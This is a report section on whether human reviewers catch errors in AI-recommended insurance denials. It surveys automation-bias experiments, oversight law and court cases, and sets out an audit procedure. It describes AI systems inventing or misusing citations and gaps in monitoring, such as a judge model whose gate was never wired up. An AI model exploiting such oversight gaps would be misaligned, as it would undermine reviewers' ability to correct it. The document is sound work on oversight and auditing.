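
### What the record shows the reviewer

The insurer controls what its reviewer sees and in what order, so it matters whether the display makes her more or less likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

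Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, as summarised by *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Both results can be true, because average accuracy can rise in either order even if seeing the AI's opinion first makes doctors more likely to accept its mistakes.

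Hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own view is therefore a sensible precaution for denials, though it takes longer. It isn't enough, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up correct answers.

**Quotations.** *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) concludes that in high-risk situations physicians are unlikely to adopt a model's conclusion without a transparent justification. Chanda and colleagues gave physicians such a justification, in the form of cited passages, and had them rate whether each passage supported the system's answer. The table shows how these ratings relate to what the physicians did next.

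| Physician's situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Was wrong, and adopted the system's correct answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Was right, and resisted the system's wrong answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

Trusting a citation is reasonable on average. On the questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 93% of the time when a majority of them found a supporting citation and 66% of the time when a majority didn't. But trusting citations also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. A validator that rejects invented quotations doesn't solve this problem, because the misleading passages are real but seem to prove more than they do.

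These figures don't establish that the citations caused the physicians to give in. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations, and the physicians rated them after seeing the answer, so a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage more generously. The lower row also covers only 48 decisions. The researchers propose a better experiment, which would show right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, one that only matches the topic, one that contradicts the answer, or no passage.

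**Explanations.** Other kinds of justification have a mixed record. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reaches a similar conclusion and notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Festor and colleagues tracked doctors' gaze and found that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but didn't look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart to investigate. The doctors seem to have rejected the unsafe advice because it clashed with their earlier assessment.

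**Contradicting evidence.** None of these experiments tested a separate list of evidence against the recommendation, like the one in the insurer's record. Such a list is worth including because it gives the reviewer something specific to check. However, an empty list could reassure her that there is nothing to find, even if the model did not search for contrary evidence.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus a confidence score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

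The score was the average rating of three models from different developers, not ChatGPT's own rating, so the result doesn't support showing a reviewer the model's own stated confidence. A confidence of 0.93 next to a wrong denial would probably make the reviewer less careful. In Chatrath and colleagues' study, the clinical systems' confidence was nearly as high for "no" verdicts as for their far more accurate "yes" verdicts. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could account for the gain. Deliberately planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than mistakes they would make themselves.

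### Workload, time and rare errors

Checking an AI recommendation can take longer than doing the work without it. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and compared AI drafts with real replies. According to C4TBH, they found that editing a draft can take more time than writing the reply from scratch, partly because the drafts contain errors and irrelevant details. A busy reviewer can avoid that work by approving the draft unedited. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify.

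None of the experiments described here varied the time per case, so they can't show how many minutes a reviewer needs. They do show that having more time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case and missed many errors, while Festor and colleagues' doctors needed about seven minutes and caught most. Chanda and colleagues expected their physicians to finish 16 questions in 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes each.

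Errors were also far more common in most of these experiments than they might be at work. They were planted in 22% of the message drafts, 33% of the drug recommendations and 50% of the flawed diagnostic advice. If only 5% of recommendations were unsafe and reviewers behaved like the doctors in Festor and colleagues' experiment, they would stop about 42 unsafe and 276 safe recommendations out of every 1,000, so only 13% of their objections would be justified. Reviewers who learned that their objections were usually wrong might well object less, but that experiment lasted only six cases and couldn't test this.

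Rare errors also make the reviewer success rate misleading. If 95% of the insurer's recommended denials are correct, a reviewer who signs all of them without reading has a success rate of 95% but catches none of the errors. The insurer should measure the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct and the share of correct ones they overturn, not just the share of reviewed claims that are decided correctly.

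### Is a success rate of 90% realistic?

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end correctly, and calculated the lowest rate at which each system's escalation rule would still meet the 76% reliability target. These break-even rates range from 66.1% for GPT-5.5 to 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Fourteen systems qualified without sending every case to a person. The table shows how many of them would still qualify at success rates derived from the experiments.

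| Where the success rate comes from | Rate | Rules that still qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by Chatrath and colleagues | 0.90 | 14 of 14 |
| Chanda and colleagues, all decisions | 0.83 | 12 |
| Trial in Pakistan, group with planted errors | 0.76 | 7 |
| Festor and colleagues, safe and unsafe advice | 0.75 | 5 |
| Chanda and colleagues, adjusted for more errors | 0.64 | 0 |

The last row is an adjustment for the kind of case that a threshold selects. The system in Chanda and colleagues' study was wrong in one decision in eight. A threshold sends the doubtful cases to people, so reviewers see many more errors than that. The published accuracy figures imply that about 45% of the verdicts that Claude Sonnet 5's rule sent to review were wrong. If reviewers got 90% of the right verdicts and 34% of the wrong ones correct, as the physicians did, their success rate would be

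0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.34 ≈ 0.65

or 0.64 without rounding the inputs. That is just below Sonnet's break-even value of 0.677 and well below GPT-5.4's 0.805.

The comparison is rough, because answering a multiple-choice question on skin disease differs from auditing a patient's record, and a clinician with the whole record might do better. Still, among these groups of doctors, only the one in Pakistan that received no planted errors reached 90%. An insurer that uses 0.9 in its calculations is assuming that reviewers catch more errors than they did in these experiments, and that their performance doesn't fall on the hardest claims.

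### From the laboratory to daily work

Some studies of real clinics suggest less deference to AI than the experiments do. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. In the simulation, by contrast, doctors sent over a third of the faulty drafts unedited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, compared notes doctors wrote with and without a chatbot's report and found no sign that they had copied the chatbot's assessments.

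The two results show that experienced staff don't automatically use whatever a system offers them, but neither shows that reviewers catch errors in practice. A doctor can edit the greeting and leave a wrong dose in place, and notes can look the same on average even if a few contain a serious mistake.

Laboratory tasks differ from daily work in ways that could make reviewers seem better or worse at catching errors than they are on the job. Participants know that researchers are watching, which may make them more careful, but nobody suffers if they are wrong. Their sessions are short (75 minutes in the trial in Pakistan), so researchers can't observe how a reviewer performs in the sixth month, after approving thousands of correct recommendations. Participants usually can't phone the plumber or ask a colleague. They also rarely learn whether they were right, but the same may be true of claims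 reviewers, since many householders accept a denial without complaint.

The field also matters, because it affects how much reviewers know independently of the AI. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis has years of training in making such diagnoses herself. A claims handler may or may not have comparable knowledge, depending on the insurer, and people hired only to approve records may never acquire it.

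### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 40 such policies and argues from earlier evidence of this kind that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. In Green's view, this gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and the software vendor shift the blame for harm to a reviewer who had little chance of preventing it.

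This would mean that rule 3 makes it easier for the insurer to introduce a model that recommends too many wrongful denials. Instead of having to show that the model is good enough to deny claims, the insurer can say that a person reviews every denial, even if she corrects only one error in three. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then has a say before the system goes into use.

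The strongest reply is that these failures come from bad working conditions, and that review works when reviewers have enough time, real authority and information of their own. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study had all three, and they stopped most of the unsafe advice. The Parliament Magazine cites child-welfare staff who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Green's own description of practice is compatible with this reply. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, reports that Green told the Financial Times overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

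The experiments support the reply only in part. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had full authority over their answers and formed an opinion first, yet when that opinion was right, they resisted only 65% of the system's wrong answers. They lacked independent information because they saw only the passages the system cited and weren't allowed to consult anything else. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study could examine the patient. This difference may explain much of the gap between the two results, but differences in how obvious the errors were could also explain it, and no experiment here separates the two explanations.

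This is a good reason for the insurer to give the reviewer the whole claim file and let her call the plumber, instead of showing her a record with two well-chosen quotations. Investigating the claim herself would take her longer, so a review that the insurer budgeted at 25 euros may cost much more, and the threshold for escalation would have to change accordingly.

The two sides agree that good conditions can make review effective, but that requiring a human reviewer doesn't create those conditions. Walter (2023) takes a position between the two and recommends using human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The organisation that wants to rely on them must provide that proof. The insurer might have it for large payments but not for denials. For denials, a second signature would then be no substitute for a better model or for having people make the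 decisions from the start.

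## Legal requirements, and cases that tested them

Some laws apply to a decision only if no person really took part in it, and others forbid certain decisions unless a qualified person makes them. An insurer may therefore break the law if its reviewer signs every denial without reading it.

The main laws mostly regulate procedure. None requires a record as specific as the insurer's, which gives a quotation for each reason and lists missing documents.

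### When a decision counts as automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't require the decision to be correct. A separate article makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so an insurer, for example, that claims human involvement must be able to show it.

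The householder has little reason to contest an automatic approval of 3,200 euros. If the model recommends denial, the insurer's third rule requires human review, and Article 22 then applies only if that review is so superficial that the decision is still solely automated.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted reviewers to have the authority to override the system and to be confident that nobody would penalise them for it. If reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed the case, their decisions might count as solely automated.

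The UK has since put the idea into the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may make significant decisions this way if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data. If the householder writes that a recent stroke kept her from turning off the water, her file contains health data, and a fully automated decision that relies even partly on that data is lawful only with her explicit consent or on narrow public-interest grounds.

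A person who later hears the householder's appeal provides the human intervention that the Act requires, but the original denial is still an automated decision under this definition because nobody took part in making it.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers may do so by regulation. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision that someone signed without reading would probably not count as entirely automated under that test, since the signer had the opportunity. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, which suggests that an unused opportunity is not enough for them.

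Guidance will have to supply the remaining detail. The ICO published a draft on 31 March 2026 and plans to use it for a statutory code (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version in the summer, but the guidance was still a draft in August, when another law firm, Arnold & Porter, published *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Arnold & Porter reads the draft as requiring active review before a decision takes effect. The firm expects the finished code to carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

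### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists most high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Home-insurance claims are not on the list, so these duties probably do not apply to the kitchen-sink system, but they would apply to a benefits office that used the same design.

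Four articles of the Act matter here: *Article 12* on logs, *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 26* on the organisations that use a system (the "deployers"), and *Article 86* on explanations. All four are in the European Commission's online edition.

Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A review screen with a "confirm" button and no way to reject the recommendation would fail this requirement. The supplier must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed a biased system even after a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, does too little to address design and working context as causes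 of automation bias.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers also have to monitor the system, tell people that they are subject to it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Banks and insurers keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events automatically, so that others can trace how they functioned. It specifies the minimum contents of these logs only for certain biometric systems, where they must include the identity of the people who verified a match. A benefits system's log could therefore comply with the wording of Article 12 without naming the reviewer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for work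 shared between people and AI, because many serious failures arise in how people delegate and oversee. For example, a complete log of the model's work would not show whether the reviewer opened the plumber's report.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, suggests that better proof would include a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns that many companies would offer an organisational chart instead. This list is advice on Article 26, not part of its text.

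The duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an old recruitment tool indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the tool's design does not change significantly. Suppliers often replace their language models, so it will matter a great deal whether a new model inside the tool counts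 as a significant change.

Under Article 86, people who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus did not postpone this article, which applies from the general date of 2 August 2026 under the amended timetable reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. Someone refused a benefit today could claim the right, and the benefits office could reply that its system isn't legally high-risk yet. The wording gives some support to both positions.

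### The United States and California

Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, ensure human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to document compliance, and must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless they grant a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind private insurers.

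Since January 2025, a California law known as SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Insurers must also let the state inspect their AI tools. A reviewer's signature alone would not satisfy the law if the software had made the decision.

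The state's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely than the UK Act. A person must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business has to give notice, explain its use of the technology on request, and in many cases offer an opt-out or a human appeal. The regulations cover dismissals and other employment decisions, so an employer can't avoid these duties by having a manager approve an automated dismissal without reviewing it. Their list of significant decisions does not include insurance claims. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with this part of the regulations.

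| Law | What it prescribes | Proof of compliance | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Procedure | General duty to demonstrate compliance | May 2018 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Procedure | General duty, with details left to guidance and a code | February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 12 | A technical function | Automatic logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design | The supplier's technical documentation | December 2027 or August 2028 |
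| AI Act, Article 26 | Procedure | Logs kept for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation to the person | None specified | August 2026, though arguably later in practice |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Procedure, including tests | Impact assessment and test records | April 2026 |
| California, health insurance | Who makes the decision | Tools open to state inspection | January 2025 |
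| California, privacy rules | Procedure and notices | Risk assessment | January 2027 |

None of these provisions sets a maximum error rate. An insurer could follow every procedure in the table and still deny many valid claims.

### Reviews that courts and journalists examined

The best-known European ruling on symbolic review concerns the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers sued under the GDPR. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that specialist staff made the decisions. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal reversed the finding in April 2023.

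The appeal court concluded that Uber's human intervention was little more than symbolic, because Uber had sent the drivers standardised messages, had not spoken to them before closing their accounts, and had not made clear what qualifications its reviewers had. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions, and in October 2023 the District Court ordered the company to pay 584,000 euros in penalties for failing to comply. On the day of its Uber ruling, the appeal court also ordered a rival company, Ola, to disclose more about its automated profiles of drivers, including fraud scores. The systems were fraud-detection and profiling software, not language models.

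Uber lost largely because it had too little evidence that anyone had read the drivers' files. Since Uber made that claim, the judges did not have to prove it false.

A person can also make the final decision but add almost nothing to it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used a statistical method, not a language model, to calculate the probability that someone would repay a loan, and banks then decided whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that only the banks made decisions, but the German court that referred the case found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

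The ruling still binds courts across the EU and applies beyond credit. If the insurer buys its model from a supplier and its own reviewers confirm 99% of the recommended denials, the householder could argue that the supplier's recommendation was the real decision. The high agreement rate wouldn't prove this, since the recommendations may be good, but the insurer would need evidence that its reviewers assessed each claim independently.

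A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract for about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which did not use a language model. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could help.

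The word "actually" is a problem for language models because a model can quote the plumber's report as its reason for a denial without having relied on it. An insurer that passed this reason on might misinform the householder. If the insurer ran an evidence-removal test on her claim, it would have a better basis for explaining what would have changed the decision.

**Time per case.** The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments it considered appropriate. Claims that didn't match went to company doctors, who could reject them in batches. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained internal records and reported in March 2023 that the doctors had denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This adds up to

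300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

for all the doctors together. State laws and the insurer's own policies required medical review, and nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Cigna disputed the account. It described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures and pointed out that the patients had already received their care.

Patients brought a class action in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge ruled on whether the complaint was legally sufficient, not on whether the reported times were accurate or the denials were unlawful. PxDx compares codes with a list and is not a language model.

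**Overturned denials.** Families of patients sued another American insurer, UnitedHealth, in 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. It is not a language model either. The families allege that the insurer used its predictions to cut off care against doctors' advice, and that over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the claims for breach of contract go ahead.

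### A regulator's review of recruitment tools

The ICO examined more recent practice in *Recruitment rewired*, a report on how employers automate hiring. The report is part of a programme in which the ICO promised to scrutinise major employers and hold them to account. It applied the data protection law described above to evidence from more than 30 employers who agreed to talk to the regulator, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026).

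The ICO's main finding on review, in *Key findings*, was that employers must assess more thoroughly how meaningful their human involvement is. The ICO also concluded that employers needed more safeguards than its evidence suggested they had. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal commentary, explains that the practical test is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome.

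An employer can fail this test even if every reviewer is careful. If software ranks 2,000 applicants and a manager reads only the top 50 applications, no person has taken part in rejecting the other 1,950. The insurer would have the same problem if it let the model close "incomplete" claims on its own and sent only formal denials to a reviewer.

The report sets out findings and expectations, so it is weaker evidence of unlawful conduct than a court ruling or a fine. It covers automated recruitment tools in general, so it should not be read as a finding about language models.

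### Invented citations in court

Courts have repeatedly held lawyers who use language models responsible for making sure that the cases they cite exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in New York, two lawyers relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, the judge ordered copies, and the two lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, stressing that they had stood by the false decisions after others questioned them. In June 2025 the High Court in England warned that lawyers who submit invented cases risk referral to their regulator and, in serious instances, contempt proceedings.

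This duty applies to the result, so a lawyer can't defend citing a nonexistent case by showing that the prompt demanded real ones or that a colleague reviewed the draft, although such precautions may reduce the penalty. Most of the laws in the table above instead require a procedure and leave the correctness of the decision to other law.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of rulings on AI-generated errors in court filings. It held more than 500 cases by the end of 2025 and has grown since. Charlotin distinguishes invented cases from false quotations and from real cases that a filing misrepresents. A quotation search like the insurer's would catch the first two, but only someone who reads the judgment can catch a misrepresentation.

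Enforcement works in court partly because judgments are public, the other side's lawyers have a motive to check them, and the judge can impose a penalty at once. But a householder whose claim is denied may never see the record, let alone the policy clause and surveyor's report it cites. The insurer can't count on claimants to find invented quotations, so it has one more reason to search for them before it sends a decision.

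The threat of penalties hasn't stopped the practice. The New York fine received worldwide attention in 2023, yet most of the cases in Charlotin's database came later. Language models also became much more common in legal work over those years, so the rise in cases doesn't mean that sanctions have no effect.

### What served as proof

The same few kinds of record decided most of these disputes, and each can mislead.

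| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | That nobody can have read the file | A reviewer may leave a file open without reading it |
| Share of recommendations that reviewers change | That reviewers sometimes disagree | A low share may mean careless reviewers or a good model |
| Share of appeals that succeed | That some denials were wrong | People who appeal may have stronger claims than those who don't |
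| Authority and qualifications | That a reviewer could have changed the outcome | She may never have used her authority |
| Logs and messages | What the reviewer opened, and what the person affected was told | System logs may leave out the reviewer's part |

Time is the most useful of these for proving that a review was not real. If the plumber's and surveyor's reports total 1,200 words and a fast reader manages 300 words a minute, reading them takes four minutes, so a reviewer who signs a denial after 20 seconds can't have read both in full. Signing after ten minutes proves much less, because the reviewer may have spent nine of them on another task.

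To make a positive case, the insurer needs several records that agree. It could log when the reviewer opened the claim, which documents she opened, what she concluded before she saw the recommendation, and whether she changed it. It should also keep a written statement of her authority, and evidence that she has used it at least occasionally without being penalized. The ICO's 2019 remark about penalties shows why this evidence matters, since a reviewer whose manager counts every overturned denial against her isn't really free to use her authority.

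Keeping logs for six months may not be enough, because a claimant can sue years after a denial. In Uber's case, missing evidence about reviewers counted against the company. But the insurer can't lawfully keep everything forever, because the GDPR limits how long organisations may store personal data. It should therefore base its retention period on how long people have to bring a claim.

### How common are breaches?

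Court rulings and press investigations start from a suspicion, so they can't show how often human review is only a formality. Uber's drivers sued because they had lost their accounts, and ProPublica had reason to investigate Cigna. Such cases rarely involve companies with careful reviewers, and they miss companies with careless ones if nobody complains or internal records stay secret.

The UnitedHealth complaint shows that the success rate of appeals is weak evidence of how many denials were wrong. According to the plaintiffs, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and about 90% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if none of the 99,800 unappealed denials were wrong, to 99.98%, if all of them were.

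The ICO's evidence is broader, but it may understate how common breaches are, because employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than others, or at least more confident that they comply. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This shows that the problem extends beyond a few notorious companies, but it doesn't measure how common it is.

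Charlotin's count can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with language models. It also misses invented citations that no one noticed, or that a judge noticed but didn't mention in a ruling.

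## How an auditor can test whether the rules are followed

An outside auditor can use prepared test claims and a sample of the insurer's real claims to estimate how often the insurer settles a claim that a person should have reviewed. Much of the work is reading claim files, so the audit needs people who understand home insurance as well as someone who can read code.

### Step 1: Write a pass condition for each rule

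Rule 3 doesn't specify whether "above 5,000 euros" refers to the amount claimed or the amount approved, which matters if a householder claims 5,200 euros and the model approves 4,900. The auditor should settle such questions with the insurer in writing before seeing any results, or the insurer can later choose the reading that excuses an awkward case. "The evidence conflicts" is harder to define. Two claims handlers can independently label 50 old files for conflicting evidence, and if they disagree on ten, a test of the software can't be much more precise than their labels.

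The pass conditions might then be:

1. Every approval or denial quotes a policy clause and an item from the claim file, and both quotations appear in the documents that the model received.
2. If a required document is missing, the record names it, the claimant receives a question about it, and the insurer makes no decision until she answers.
3. Every claim that meets one of the three review conditions enters the review queue, and a person decides it before the insurer pays or sends a denial.
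4. Every request outside the system's authority ends in "refuse", and the log shows no attempt to carry it out.

Each condition also needs a tolerance. Zero is reasonable for the 5,000-euro limit, because ordinary code can apply it without error. For conflicting evidence, the auditor and the insurer might accept breaches in up to 2% of unreviewed claims.

### Step 2: Find out what enforces each rule

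For each rule, the auditor asks which part of the system would stop a breach, then tries to get past it. On a copy of the live system, the auditor can bypass the model and feed a hand-written record, such as an approval of 7,400 euros with no reason for review, directly to the code that processes the model's output. If the copy processes the payment, only the model's behaviour has been keeping such claims out of the payment run.

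The auditor should test the schema in the same way instead of trusting a setting. *Structured Output*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that some models ignore the "strict" option, so developers still have to validate the output.

A check can also detect faults without triggering any action. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their own company's ordering assistant for a coffee brand. A judge model scored each conversation, and an automatic gate was supposed to stop faulty ones. In 220 test conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, mostly at the step where the customer confirms the order. The gate stopped none of these because nobody had connected it to the judge's notes. It reacted only to missing replies, crashes and a few fixed checks.

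The insurer would have the same problem if the model correctly filled in the reason for review but the routing code never read that field.

### Step 3: Submit test claims in pairs

The two claims in a pair are identical except for one fact that should change the outcome.

| Rule | First claim | Second claim | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record with an exact quotation | One word of the quotation changed | The validator accepts the first and rejects the second |
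| 2 | Repair estimate in the file | Estimate removed | The system decides the first and asks for the estimate in the second |
| 3, sum | 4,999 euros | 5,001 euros | Only the second enters the queue |
| 3, conflict | Surveyor confirms a sudden break | Surveyor reports weeks of damp | Only the second enters the queue |
| 3, denial | Leak on the policy's last day | Leak one day later | The model recommends denial of the second, which enters the queue |
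| 4 | Householder asks for payment | She asks for an earlier policy start date | The system decides the first and refuses the second |

A system that sent every claim to a person would pass the second half of each pair for rule 3, so only the first half would reveal the fault. The auditor should build several dozen pairs per condition from different claims, including awkward ones. For example, the 5,100 euros might be split across two invoices of 2,600 and 2,500, or a scan might give the sum as "5.001,00". The evidence-removal test uses similar pairs to check whether the decision relied on a document.

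Somebody also has to read each run. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) tested five models on cases they labelled in advance as violations or safe controls. When they read all 600 runs, they changed 32 of the labels (5.3%).

Pairs also make it easier to test for a suspected weakness. Suppose the auditor suspects that the model overlooks conflicts when the surveyor's report is a scan. The auditor submits 100 conflicting claims twice, once with a text file and once with a scan. Claims with the same result both times don't help to tell the formats apart. If the system misses nine conflicts only in the scan and one only in the text, and the format really made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of

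2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 0.021

so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is the exact McNemar test, which *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) uses to compare how often AI agents break rules under two conditions.

### Step 4: Reconcile the records, the queue and the final decisions

The auditor now turns to last year's real claims and matches three lists by claim number: the model's records, the review queue, and the payments and denial letters. A program can do this for every claim. It looks for four kinds of mismatch:

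- a payment above 5,000 euros, or a recommended denial, with no entry in the queue
- a review dated after the payment or the letter
- an entry that left the queue without a decision by a named person
- a payment or letter with no record behind it

The auditor should take the sums from the payment system, because a record that misstates the sum would hide a breach. The record may be missing other relevant facts. For example, if the insurer has a rule about repair firms under investigation, the auditor can tell that a payment broke the rule only by checking the insurer's list of those firms.

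Reconciliation finds breaches of the strict conditions. It can't find a conflict between two reports if the model never reported one.

### Step 5: Sample the claims that nobody reviewed

An auditor who examines only the queue will miss every claim with an overlooked conflict, because those claims never enter it. The auditor has to draw a random sample from the unreviewed claims and have people read the full files. The insurer shouldn't choose the sample. Sampling live claims also helps because a system may behave differently under test than in use.

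Suppose the readers find no breach in 299 claims. If 1% of unreviewed claims were breaches, the probability of this result would be

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

That is just under 5%, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 1%. When a sample contains no breaches, the upper limit on the rate at this confidence level is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

If the readers find three breaches in 300 claims, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be higher. The upper bound is the rate p at which three or fewer breaches would occur only 5% of the time:

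Σₖ₌₀³ C(300, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

The solution is p = 2.56%. The insurer would therefore fail a tolerance of 2%, even though the sample rate is half that.

These bounds describe unreviewed claims, and the breach rate among them can be low even when the escalation rule is poor. Suppose the insurer decided 20,000 claims without review and sent 400 to a person because the evidence conflicted. A breach rate of 1% would mean 200 overlooked conflicts, so the system would have missed 200 of 600 conflicts, or one in three.

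Readers also miss defects. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people independently read 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 while the other found them in nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one reader had overlooked a real defect. If the insurance readers catch only 80% of breaches, the upper bound on the breach rate from 299 clean claims rises from 1% to 1.25%.

**Risk groups.** Overlooked conflicts are likelier in files with two expert reports, so it makes sense to read more of those. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 unreviewed claims have two reports. The auditor reads 200 of them and 200 of the others, and finds ten breaches in the first group and one in the second. The overall estimate weights each group by its size:

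(1,000 × 10/200 + 19,000 × 1/200) / 20,000 = 0.7%

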